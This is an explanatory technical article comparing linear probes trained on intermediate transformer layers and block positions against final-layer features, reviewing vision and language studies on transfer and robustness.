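# Linear probes on intermediate layers versus final-layer features for transfer learning and robustness

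## What is a linear probe, and why is the last layer the usual choice?

Transfer learning reuses a neural network trained on one task to solve another, usually one with far less data. The form that takes the least compute leaves the trained network unchanged. An engineer runs the new images or texts through the network, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a small linear classifier, called a linear probe, on those numbers. The frozen network is called the backbone, and its original training is called pretraining.

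A network computes its output in layers, and a linear probe can be trained on the features from any of them. Researchers have long used the last layer by default. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, call this the standard practice but report that it is often not the best choice, in both vision and language models. Still, a sound argument and some early measurements support using the last layer.

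### How a probe works

A network with L layers is a chain of functions. The first layer takes the input x, each later layer takes the output of the one before it, and the last produces a score for every class. In the notation of Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, the output of layer l is

$$r_l(x) = (f_l \circ f_{l-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_1)(x),$$

a vector of $d_l$ numbers. Researchers call these numbers features, activations or a representation, more or less interchangeably. A linear probe on layer l computes

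$$W_l\, r_l(x) + b_l.$$

With C classes, $W_l$ is a table of C rows and $d_l$ columns and $b_l$ is a list of C offsets, so each class gets a weighted sum of the features as its score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training then looks for the $W_l$ and $b_l$ with the smallest cross-entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i),$$

which is the average penalty, over N training examples, for giving a low probability to the correct label $y_i$. The weights of the backbone stay fixed throughout.

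Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that fitting such a probe is a convex problem. The optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, so a bad score is evidence about the features rather than bad luck in training. The main exception is a layer with so many features that the probe memorises its training set. The first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier they studied, have a few million features each, so the number of features has to be reduced before fitting a probe.

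### Probing and fine-tuning

The main alternative, fine-tuning, starts from the same backbone but trains the backbone's weights along with the new classifier. In ViT-B, a standard image network, this means adjusting about 87 million weights. ViT-B produces features of 768 numbers, so a linear probe for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the usual benchmark of labelled photographs, has only 769,000 numbers to train (768 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 offsets).

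Linear probes also need less storage, because each new task adds only a small probe to a shared backbone, while fine-tuning adds a complete new copy of the network. In *Head2Toe*, a paper on linear heads that draw on every layer, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) consider fine-tuning impractical for this reason on small devices or across many tasks.

Training a linear probe also takes less computation than fine-tuning, which runs the whole network forwards and backwards at every training step. With a frozen backbone, an image's features never change, so an engineer can compute them once, save them to disk and train the probe from the file. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, but could read saved features for about 6,000 images a second. The speedup shrinks if the training recipe crops or flips images at random,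 because each altered copy needs its own pass through the network.

Fine-tuning gives higher accuracy than probing. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares the two methods on ImageNet. A ViT-B pretrained with MAE, a method in which the network learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, reaches 67.7% with a probe and 83.6% with fine-tuning. A ViT-B pretrained with DINO, which also needs no labels but trains the network to give matching outputs for different views of an image, reaches 77.3% with a probe and 82.8% with fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figures come from the original papers, which used their own training recipes, so the gaps are approximate.

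*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that fine-tuning does better than a linear probe on test data that resemble the training data, but can do worse when the test data are very different. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features, which a probe does not change.

### One vector, several names

The layer $f_L$, which turns features into class scores, is itself linear. Most people probe its input, the vector $r_{L-1}(x)$. Some papers call this vector the "last layer" representation, because only the class scores come after it. Others count $f_L$ as a layer and say "penultimate layer" instead. Uselis and Oh use both terms in one abstract. Evci and colleagues describe the vector as the output of the formerly penultimate layer, because that layer becomes the last one when the engineer removes the old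 output head.

The term "final-layer features" avoids the counting problem. An intermediate layer is any layer before the one that produces these features. "Last-layer retraining", a common remedy for classifiers that rely on misleading cues, refits $f_L$ on the final-layer features, so it is a linear probe.

The word "layer" is also ambiguous. In older networks it often means a single set of weights, while in newer ones it can mean a block containing several. Odonnat and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving depth as a percentage of the network.

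### Inside a transformer

Most current backbones are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text and square patches in an image. A ViT-B with patches of 16 by 16 pixels turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers, and adds one extra token that belongs to no patch. Twelve blocks of the same design then update all 197 vectors in turn. In the common arrangement, a block takes the token vectors x and computes

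$$u = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}_1(x)), \qquad x' = u + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{Norm}_2(u)\big).$$

Normalisation brings each vector to a standard scale. Attention passes information between tokens by adding to each vector a weighted mixture of transformed vectors from the others. The feedforward network, the second half of the block, processes each token separately. The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, the non-linear function σ acts on each entry, and $W_2$ shrinks the result back to the original width. In ViT-L, the next size up, $W_1$ expands the vector from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. The wide vector between $W_1$ and $W_2$ is the feedforward activation. Some large models multiply it, entry by entry, by a second projection of the input before applying $W_2$.

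Each half of the block adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Odonnat and colleagues cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for this way of describing transformers. Probing "layer l" of a transformer usually means probing the residual stream after block l, and the stream after the last block is the standard baseline. The stream has the same width at every depth, so probes on different blocks have the same number of weights. Probes can also be attached at other points, and Odonnat and colleagues distinguish eight in each block.

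A probe needs one vector per image, but the block outputs 197. One solution is to read only the extra token, known as the summary token or CLS. Another is to average the patch tokens, which is called average pooling. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports that a first attempt at averaging performed very poorly because of the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, the two methods worked about equally well.

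That network was trained from start to finish with its pooling method in place, whereas in a frozen backbone, pretraining has already determined which tokens hold the information. With the MAE backbone above, the summary token gives 67.7% and plain averaging gives 66.7%, but *Attention, Please!* reaches 75.6% by learning which patches to weight most heavily. The same method adds only half a point for DINO, whose pretraining objective uses the summary token. *Learning Sparse Visual Representations via Spatial-Semantic Factorization* (2026) also found that the best choice of tokens depends on the pretraining method. Some papers use both the summary token and the patches. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026), for example, joins the summary token to the average of the patches and trains its probe on the combined vector, which is twice as long.

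A better pooling method can add eight points without a change of layer, so anyone comparing depths can easily mistake it for a better layer. Odonnat and colleagues average over patches or words at every depth and leave out the special tokens. This makes their layers comparable with one another, but their baseline is not the summary-token probe that many users of these models would run.

### The case for the last layer

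During pretraining of a classifier, a linear layer sits directly on top of the final-layer features, and the loss can fall only if that layer separates the classes. Training therefore shapes these features for the same kind of linear readout that a probe performs. If the new task resembles the old one, a different weighting of the same features should solve it. Using the last layer by default also means the user doesn't have to choose one.

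Using only the last layer is mainly a habit in classification. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) trains its ImageNet probe on the summary token alone, but to estimate how far away each part of a scene is, it trains a linear layer on features from four evenly spaced layers of the network.

Alain and Bengio supplied the classic measurements. They froze trained image classifiers and fitted a separate probe at each of many depths, always to predict the classes that the network itself had learned. These are some of their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where guessing at random would give an error of 0.999:

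| Position of the probe | Channels | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| Block 3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| Block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| Block 16 (last) | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The error declines across the 16 blocks, rising only once, by one point at block 8. It also declines smoothly in Inception v3 and, apart from one minor irregularity, in a small network for handwritten digits.

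This pattern arises because linear separability increases with depth, meaning that a linear classifier can better use the information about the label. The amount of that information cannot increase, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone.

Alain and Bengio kept the ResNet-50 probes small by averaging each channel over the image, which left the early probes with 256 features and the last ones with 2,048. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra features. They probably don't explain all of it, since the error also falls steadily between blocks of the same width, and in Inception v3 every probe received 1,000 randomly chosen features.

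The more serious limit is that the probes predicted the network's own training classes. Alain and Bengio noted that one could use other labels, but their experiments did not. Odonnat and colleagues later probed every layer of a pretrained ViT-B on four datasets, then fine-tuned the network on each dataset and probed it again. Before fine-tuning, the last layer was strong on the datasets closest to the pretraining images, while intermediate layers did comparatively better as the data became less similar to those images. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers on all four datasets. A network trained on the same task that the probe tests should show the steady rise that Alain and Bengio saw, so that rise is weak evidence about any other task.

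### When later layers are too specific

In an earlier experiment, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, 2014) tested whether features learned on one task work on another. They split ImageNet at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. They then copied and froze the first n layers of network A, added new layers on top and trained only those on B. If the features at layer n are general, this hybrid should do as well as a network trained on B from the start, which reached 62.5% accuracy. As a control, they built the same kind of hybrid from network B's first n layers, so the task stayed the same.

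Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, and accuracy fell from layer 3 onwards. At layers 3 to 5, most of the loss also appeared in the control, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training and the new upper layers could not recover that adaptation. At layers 6 and 7, most of the loss came instead from features that were too specific to A's classes.

This was worse when the tasks were less similar. Accuracy had dropped 8 points by the final layer when the researchers split the classes at random, and 25 points when they divided them into 551 man-made and 449 natural classes.

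The experiment uses a linear probe on final-layer features only when n = 7, where the output layer is the only new layer. Smaller values of n add more new layers (five when n = 3), which together can compute functions that no linear classifier can. The losses of 8 and 25 points at n = 7 therefore apply to ordinary linear probes, and they show that final-layer features become less useful as the new task differs more from the old one. The experiment does not settle whether a probe on layer 4 would have done better, because the features there may be more general and still not linearly separable. An intermediate layer is better only if the probe gains more from generality than it loses from reduced separability.

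### Two kinds of shift

In Yosinski and colleagues' experiment, the new task had its own training data. A different problem arises when the data change after the probe is trained. Papers call both situations "out-of-distribution", which causes much confusion.

Pretraining–downstream shift is the difference between the data and task used for pretraining and those used to train the probe. Evci and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to mean this shift. Train–test shift is the difference between the probe's training data and its test data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* uses "out-of-distribution" to mean train–test shift. Uselis and Oh, who test whether intermediate layers make classifiers more robust, also study shifts within a dataset rather than transfer to a new task.

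Suppose a backbone was trained only on photographs, and a user trains a probe on labelled sketches and tests it on other sketches. The probe's weights can adjust to sketches, but the probe will work well only if the layer still contains the details that distinguish one drawing from another, such as the paths of thin lines. A photo classifier may have lost some of these details by its last layers, in which case an earlier layer that responds to fine lines could help.

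Now suppose the user trains a probe on clean photographs and tests it on noisy ones. The probe's weights are fixed after training, so its accuracy depends on whether the features stay roughly the same when the image becomes noisy. The layer that helped with sketches responds to fine lines, but it may also respond to speckles, which could reduce accuracy. A layer that smooths away fine detail might work well on noisy images but be of little use for sketches.

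The same images can be used for either test. CIFAR-10-C consists of small pictures in ten classes with noise, blur or other damage added. In their main comparison, Odonnat and colleagues train probes on 8,000 damaged pictures and test them on 2,000 others with the same damage. In a separate experiment, they train on 50,000 clean pictures and test on damaged ones. They describe both as distribution shift, but only the second measures how well a probe classifies pictures with damage that was absent from its training data.

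## When does an intermediate layer of a vision model transfer better than the last?

In 2025, one research group found that intermediate layers helped only in vision models that learn by predicting an image piece by piece, while another found excellent intermediate features in a model trained with a very different method. Later experiments suggest that much of this disagreement came from the choice of test data. They also suggest that the choice of layer often matters less than where the probe is attached within a transformer block, because some places work much better than others.

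### Does the training method decide?

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, mainly studied language models, where some intermediate layer beat the last on nearly every task. To see whether the same holds for images, they probed the layers of five vision transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four of them: ViT, which learns from labelled images; BEiT and MAE, which learn to fill in hidden patches; and DINOv2, the successor of DINO. In the fifth, AIM, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. AIM is autoregressive, meaning it learns to predict each patch from the patches before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.

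Skean and colleagues also measured the entropy of each layer's token vectors, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation among them. In AIM, entropy dipped in the middle layers, where accuracy peaked. They had seen the same dip in autoregressive language models, and they concluded that autoregressive training makes a network compress its input in the middle layers and that this compression produces the useful intermediate features.

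A single autoregressive model is weak evidence for that conclusion, since AIM may differ from the other four in more than its training objective. The choice of test data is a bigger problem. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that the other four models' pretraining data already included ImageNet. A last layer should do well on images like those it was trained on, for the same reason that Alain and Bengio's curves rose to the end. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether intermediate layers help with unfamiliar images.

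The model in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a counterexample. Its contrastive training pulls the vector for an image towards the vector for its own caption and away from those of other captions, with no patch-by-patch predictions. The largest version's vision network has 50 layers and 1.9 billion weights, and it learned from 5.4 billion image–text pairs, then 22 million captioned videos.

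The output of this network is very good at what the network was trained to do. Without further training, it can classify images by comparing them with the class names, and it averages 86.6% on six ImageNet-style test sets. For other uses, the best features were in intermediate layers, at a different depth for each task. On language tasks, such as answering questions about a picture, these layers rivalled AIMv2-3B, a strong model whose pretraining includes writing captions. On spatial tasks, such as estimating depth, they rivalled DINOv2-g, one of the strongest models for such tasks.

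Bolya and colleagues then continued training the network to bring these features to its output. For language tasks, they trained it together with a language model. For spatial tasks, they mainly trained the output to reproduce the network's own frozen internal features, with some guidance from SAM 2, a model that outlines objects. The spatial version set a record of 66.0 on COCO, the main benchmark for detecting objects. This result shows that the internal features were good enough to serve as a training target, but it doesn't measure how well a linear probe on an intermediate layer would perform, because the network had been retrained and had a detector attached.

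The main change in this case was the task. A vector that only has to match a caption can omit each object's exact location, even if the photograph is of a familiar kind. In Skean and colleagues' vision test, neither the task nor the images changed much.

### Unfamiliar images

In their March paper, Odonnat and colleagues ran an earlier and broader version of the fine-tuning comparison described in the previous section. They tested new images directly by probing a ViT-B before and after fine-tuning it on each of 11 datasets: flowers, pets, clip art, sketches, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and five versions of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur, snow or reduced contrast. Before fine-tuning, the model had learned to classify ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. For each damaged version of CIFAR-10, they trained and tested the probes on images with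 the same damage.

The last layers again did well on flowers and ordinary CIFAR-10 images but lost accuracy on corrupted ones, more for speckle noise than for reduced contrast. Fine-tuning moved the best layer to the end on every dataset. This ViT is not autoregressive, so autoregressive training can't fully explain why intermediate layers are useful.

Odonnat and colleagues had no direct measure of shift, so they ordered the datasets by how well the fine-tuned network did on them. This is a rough substitute, because noise also destroys detail, which makes a picture harder to classify whatever the pretraining was. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and its damaged versions is more convincing, because the classes are the same and the main difference is the damage. The damaged sets also have fewer training pictures, 8,000 instead of 50,000, but a small training set doesn't seem to be enough to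 produce the effect, since the last layer did well on the flower dataset with only 1,020.

An older experiment limits what we can conclude from the fine-tuning result. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, fine-tuned six networks on 15 classes from a dataset and then examined five held-out classes. They used one dataset of everyday images, with five kinds of flower held out, and one of Chinese calligraphy, with artists as the classes. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on 500 examples of the held-out classes and tested it on 360 more. They also clustered the features without labels and scored how well the clusters matched the true classes, from 0 to 1.

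In one example from a ViT, the clustering score was 0.24 at layer 1, 0.69 at layer 7 and 0.53 at layer 12. Intermediate layers were also best in two other networks, PViT and PoolFormer. Fine-tuning may therefore move the best layer to the end only for the classes it trains on. An engineer who fine-tunes a network on one set of classes and later adds more can't assume the last layer will be best for the new ones.

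In Swin, another of the six networks, the last stage was best. Each network's curve had a similar shape on both datasets, even though flowers and calligraphy have little in common. The curves differed a lot between networks, so the network's design seems to affect the best depth as well. Dyballa and colleagues had five new classes per dataset, too few to measure these differences very precisely.

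### Eight places to probe in each block

All the layer curves so far come from the output of each block. The March paper also probed positions inside the blocks and found that the feedforward activation gave the best result on 7 of the 11 datasets: the five damaged ones, clip art and sketches. On those, it beat the best residual-stream layer by 1.0 to 3.7 points, but on CIFAR-10, flowers and pets it was 5.0 to 6.8 points worse. These results, from a single ViT-B, give no clear rule for which position to probe.

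In November 2026, Odonnat and colleagues published a much larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. Its vision half covers 15 models, with 22 million to 7 billion weights, from four families: supervised ViT, DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and AIMv2, an autoregressive family that learns to predict both image patches and text. The 18 datasets include images of food, pets and aircraft, satellite images, drawings, wildlife-camera photos and microscope images of cells.

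For each of the 270 pairs of a model and a dataset, the researchers fitted a separate probe at each of eight positions in every block. Including further tests on damaged pictures, they fitted nearly 90,000 probes. The table gives the share of pairs in which the best probe in the whole network was at each position, where x is a block's input and x′ is its output.

| Position in the block | Vector | Width in ViT-L | Share of pairs where best |
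|---|---|---|---|
| First normalisation | $\mathrm{Norm}_1(x)$ | 1,024 | 6.3% |
| Attention output | $\mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}_1(x))$ | 1,024 | 7.4% |
| Residual stream after attention | $u$ | 1,024 | 3.7% |
| Second normalisation | $\mathrm{Norm}_2(u)$ | 1,024 | 9.3% |
| First feedforward projection | $W_1\mathrm{Norm}_2(u)$ | 4,096 | 0.4% |
| Feedforward activation | $\sigma(W_1\mathrm{Norm}_2(u))$ | 4,096 | 64.8% |
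| Feedforward output | $W_2\,\sigma(W_1\mathrm{Norm}_2(u))$ | 1,024 | 2.2% |
| Residual stream after the block | $x'$ | 1,024 | 5.9% |

The residual stream after a block, which is the usual choice, was best in only about one in 17 pairs, even when any depth could be chosen.

To separate the effect of depth from the effect of position, Odonnat and colleagues defined three gains. Let $\mathrm{acc}(\ell, m)$ be the test accuracy of a probe at depth ℓ, as a percentage of the network, and position m. The baseline is the residual stream after the last block, and the gain at any other place is the difference from it:

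$$g(\ell, m) = \mathrm{acc}(\ell, m) - \mathrm{acc}(100, \text{stream}).$$

The layer gain keeps to the residual stream and takes the best depth. The module gain keeps to the last block and takes the best position. The joint gain takes the best combination:

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_{\ell}\, g(\ell, \text{stream}), \qquad G_{\text{module}} = \max_{m}\, g(100, m), \qquad G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell,\,m}\, g(\ell, m).$$

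Odonnat and colleagues call these oracle gains because finding the best layer requires the test results. These gains are upper bounds, and a layer chosen without those results would gain less.

The joint gain averages about 2.2 points over the 15 models and reaches about 10 points in the best cases. By definition, it can't be smaller than the layer gain or the module gain, but the definitions don't determine which of those two is larger. The module gain was usually larger, even though the layer search had more opportunities for a lucky result. These networks have between 12 and 40 blocks, so the layer gain is the best of 12 to 40 attempts, while the module gain is the best of only eight.

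For a vision transformer, moving the probe within the last block often helps more than moving it to an earlier block. The best depth varied, but the most common location of the best probe was the feedforward activation of the final block. The best features in these results were intermediate mainly because they came from inside a block, and less often because they came from the middle of the network.

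Results for one model, DINOv2-L, show how much this depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | Last block, residual stream | Last block, feedforward activation | Best place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| Food | 91.7 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 85.3 | 85.9 | 87.3 |
| Sketches | 73.9 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
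| Aircraft | 70.3 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| Quick doodles (Quickdraw) | 59.6 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Cell microscopy (RxRx1) | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 |

For food and sketches, no other location beats the feedforward activation of the last block. Depth clearly matters for doodles, where changing position within that block adds 3.4 points and moving to another block adds a further 5. Odonnat and colleagues report that intermediate layers beat the last by a wide margin on Quickdraw, a doodle dataset, in the 307-million-weight model of every family.

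These results also show that an intermediate layer can beat the last one without autoregressive training, since this happened on doodles in all three families that are not autoregressive. The gains were not unusually large in AIMv2, the one autoregressive family. Its best probe removed 10.8% of the baseline's errors, compared with 15.7% in ViT, 12.1% in DINOv2 and 7.6% in DINOv3. However, AIMv2 also learns from text, so this is not a repeat of the original AIM experiment, and autoregressive training may still have some influence on which depth is best.

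### A fixed choice

Searching a whole network for the best probe is a lot of work, so Odonnat and colleagues tested always using the feedforward activation of the last block, which they call Act@100. It beat the baseline in 63.7% of the 270 pairs and, by their calculation, recovered on average 41.9% of the joint gain. The best residual-stream layer recovered 31.9%, even though it was chosen using the test results. The best feedforward activation at any depth recovered 78.1%.

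The 41.9% figure overstates how reliable the rule is. Averaged over the 15 models, Act@100 adds only about 0.3 points, roughly an eighth of the average joint gain. The two numbers differ so much because the rule sometimes lowers accuracy sharply, as in ViT-B, where the average falls from 61.8% to 55.2%. The percentage seems to count such losses as zero recovery, since dividing the published gains directly would give a much lower average. Counting losses as zero favours Act@100 in the comparison with the best residual-stream layer, because the search for that layer includes the last layer and so can never score below zero.

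Without ViT-B, the average gain is about 0.8 points. The rule raises the average by 0.5 to 1.6 points for every size of DINOv2 and AIMv2, and by 2 to 3 points for the two larger ViTs. It lowers the average for three of the four sizes of DINOv3.

The failure in ViT-B fits the March results, in which the feedforward activation of a ViT-B was also the best position in intermediate layers when the shift was large, but its accuracy dropped sharply in the last layers. In the November study, intermediate feedforward activations in the ViT models still beat the baseline on most datasets. An engineer using ViT-B would therefore need both the right position and the right depth, and the fixed rule specifies only the position.

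### Do harder datasets gain more?

If shift makes intermediate features more useful, gains should be larger on datasets that differ more from the pretraining data. Odonnat and colleagues could not measure that difference directly, so they used the baseline probe's average error over all 15 models as a proxy, which they called transfer difficulty. Across the 18 datasets, the joint gain tended to rise with transfer difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings).

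The rule Act@100 also did better on the harder datasets. Among the models with 307 million weights, it improved 25 of 28 results on wildlife camera photos, cell microscopy images and the five kinds of drawing and painting in the DomainNet collection, by an average of 1.8 points.

Some of the correlation arises because accurate probes have less room to improve. A probe that already scores 99.6% on flowers can gain at most 0.4 points, while one that scores 60% on doodles can gain up to 40. The datasets rank differently by the share of errors removed. In DINOv2-L, the best probe removes about 38% of the errors on satellite images, 21% on doodles and 6% on cell microscopy. By the measure of transfer difficulty, satellite images are one of the easiest datasets and cell microscopy is the hardest.

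Difficulty and shift are different. Satellite images look very unlike everyday photographs, but this dataset has only ten classes, and probes separate them easily. The cell dataset has 1,139 classes, which would make it hard even for a network with suitable pretraining. The correlation is consistent with the idea that shift creates the gains, but the contrast between clean and damaged CIFAR-10 pictures is better evidence because the classes stay the same. A further experiment, with probes trained only on clean pictures, also supports this idea but concerns shift between training and test data.

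Odonnat and colleagues also found that using an intermediate layer gave smaller gains in model families with more pretraining. The gains were largest for ViT, which by their count processed about 0.25 trillion image tokens during pretraining, followed by DINOv2 (1.75 trillion), AIMv2 (3.15 trillion) and DINOv3 (3.90 trillion). A network with broader pretraining is more likely to have processed something similar to the new images, which would leave less for an earlier layer to add.

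With only four families, that order could easily have another cause, since the families also differ in design, training objective and data. Odonnat and colleagues describe the finding as observational. The order also depends on whether pretraining is counted in tokens or images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 process ten crops of each image, which raises their token counts. Counted in images, AIMv2 had about three times as much pretraining as DINOv3 (12.3 billion against 4.1 billion) but still had the larger gains.

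The ViT family had the largest gains, but its baseline is unusual. On flowers, the final residual stream gives 98.3% in ViT-B but only 87.2% in ViT-H, which is seven times larger. A weak baseline leaves more room for any other probe to improve on it. Model size made no significant difference to the gains within any family, although three or four sizes per family are too few to rule out a modest effect.

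### Is the feedforward activation better, or only wider?

The feedforward activation is four times as wide as the residual stream in most of these models, and less than three times as wide in those with the gated design, so a probe on it has more weights to fit. In ViT-L, a probe for 100 classes has about 410,000 weights on the feedforward activation and 102,000 on the residual stream. Some of the advantage could come from these extra weights.

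Odonnat and colleagues ran a control for width. They compared the feedforward activation with the vector just before the non-linearity, $W_1\mathrm{Norm}_2(u)$, which has exactly the same width. These are the average accuracies over the 18 datasets for the 307-million-weight models, all in the last block:

| Model | Residual stream | Before the non-linearity | Feedforward activation |
|---|---|---|---|
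| ViT-L | 66.0 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| DINOv2-L | 78.0 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| DINOv3-L | 79.8 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| AIMv2-L | 79.4 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

The vector before the non-linearity does worse than the much narrower residual stream in all four models. Odonnat and colleagues conclude that width alone can't explain the result.

That is correct, but the control is weaker than it looks. The wide vector before the non-linearity is a linear function of the narrow vector $z = \mathrm{Norm}_2(u)$. A linear probe with weights V and offsets b computes

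$$V(W_1 z) + b = (VW_1)\,z + b,$$

which is just another linear probe on z. The same holds after averaging over patches, since averaging is also linear. The 4,096 numbers therefore contain no more than 1,024 independent ones, and the larger probe can't compute anything that a probe on z could not. The control shows that repeating the same information in a wider vector doesn't help. The numbers in the feedforward activation are not redundant in this way, because the non-linearity makes them different functions of the input. A fairer test would shrink the feedforward activation to 1,024 numbers before fitting the probe, or expand the residual stream to 4,096 with a random non-linear layer. Until someone runs a comparison like that, it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from what pretraining put in the feedforward network and how much from having more non-linear features of any kind.

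The March paper suggests that expanding to a wider vector may separate patterns that share dimensions in the residual stream, and that the non-linearity may then remove some of the noise. The second projection could undo this separation, which would be consistent with the feedforward output being among the worst positions in that study.

Averaging over patches may also contribute. If a feature is strongly positive on a few patches and slightly negative on the rest, these values can cancel in a plain average. The non-linearity suppresses most negative values before the averaging, so the few strong patches still affect the result. This would help the feedforward activation only when the probe averages over patches, as in the November study. In the March study, the probe read the summary token instead, and the feedforward activation did much worse than the residual stream on CIFAR-10, flowers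 and pets. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation is tentative.

The choice of tokens seems to matter a lot. Both studies probed a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and they share nine datasets. On eight of them, the November baseline, which averages the patch tokens after the last block, beats the March study's best residual-stream layer, which uses the summary token. On CIFAR-100 the difference is more than five points. The November study also rescaled the features and trained its probes without random crops, which may account for part of the difference.

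## Is the best layer also in the middle for language and audio models?

The best layer to probe in a language model is seldom the last, but it isn't always in the middle either. Some studies find it near mid-depth, and others find it near the top or in the first few layers. The best layer seems to depend on the pretraining objective, the task and the pooling method.

### Middle layers on text tasks

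The best-known evidence for middle layers comes from the text experiments of Skean and colleagues, who compared models with different designs. Pythia and Llama 3 are transformers trained to predict each token from the ones before it. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Mamba also predicts the next token, but it is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. LLM2Vec is a version of Llama 3 trained further so that each token can also draw on later tokens.

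At every layer, Skean and colleagues turned each text into a single vector and scored the vectors on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Averaged over the tasks, the best layer beat the last by between 2 and 16 percentage points, and it was often near mid-depth. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, an earlier paper from the same group, gave the average scores for three models:

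| Model | Weights | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec | 8 billion | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| Mamba | 130 million | 46.9 | 50.9 |

MTEB trains a linear probe for only ten of these 32 tasks, the classification tasks. For the other 22, it compares the vectors directly, for example to check whether sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. If a layer has a few large features unrelated to meaning, they distort every direct comparison, but a trained probe can give them weights near zero. A linear probe may therefore gain less from a middle layer than the MTEB averages suggest.

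### Entropy, curvature and invariance

To explain the gains, Skean and colleagues measured three kinds of property at each layer. The first is the entropy of the token vectors. Let Z be a table with one row for each token of a text, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy is

$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

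If all the vectors lie along one direction, the entropy is 0, and if they spread evenly over k directions, it is log k.

Curvature describes the path from one token's vector to the next. With $v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$ as the step between neighbouring tokens, it is the average angle between successive steps in a text of L tokens:

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2} \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}^\top v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right).$$

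The third property is invariance, meaning small changes to a text barely change its vector. Skean and colleagues split words and added typos in copies of each text, then compared the copies with three scores. InfoNCE measures how well each copy can be matched to another copy of the same text among copies of other texts. LiDAR compares the spread among copies of one text with the spread between texts. DiME compares pairs of copies of the same text with random pairs.

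All of these measures tracked task scores closely across the layers of Pythia-410M, and DiME tracked them most closely. In BERT, LiDAR and a version of entropy that compares whole texts instead of tokens were the closest. These results cover only two small models. Neighbouring layers also have similar values on almost any measure, so a strong correlation across the layers of one model is weaker evidence than it looks.

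The direction of the DiME result also doesn't fit the idea that the better layers do well by discarding noise. A higher DiME score should mean that a layer is more stable under typing errors, but in Pythia the score correlated negatively with task scores, so the better layers were less stable by this measure.

Mamba shows that an earlier layer can be better than the last without a dip in entropy, which is a problem for the entropy explanation. In Pythia, entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, where Skean and colleagues argue that compression produces good features. In Mamba, entropy is nearly flat, yet the best layer beat the last by 4.0 points, slightly more than in Pythia.

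*Does Representation Matter?* also compared entropy with accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In Llama3-8B, lower entropy in the intermediate layers went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.43), but Mamba2-8B showed no such relationship. Mamba2 answered only 26.8% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options, so there was little real variation in performance for entropy to predict.

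### Position matters more than depth alone

The language half of *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* by Odonnat and colleagues is a more direct test because it used only linear probes. It covered nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, with 1 to 12 billion weights, and 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. As in their vision experiments, the researchers averaged features over tokens and probed eight positions in every block, training more than 54,000 probes.

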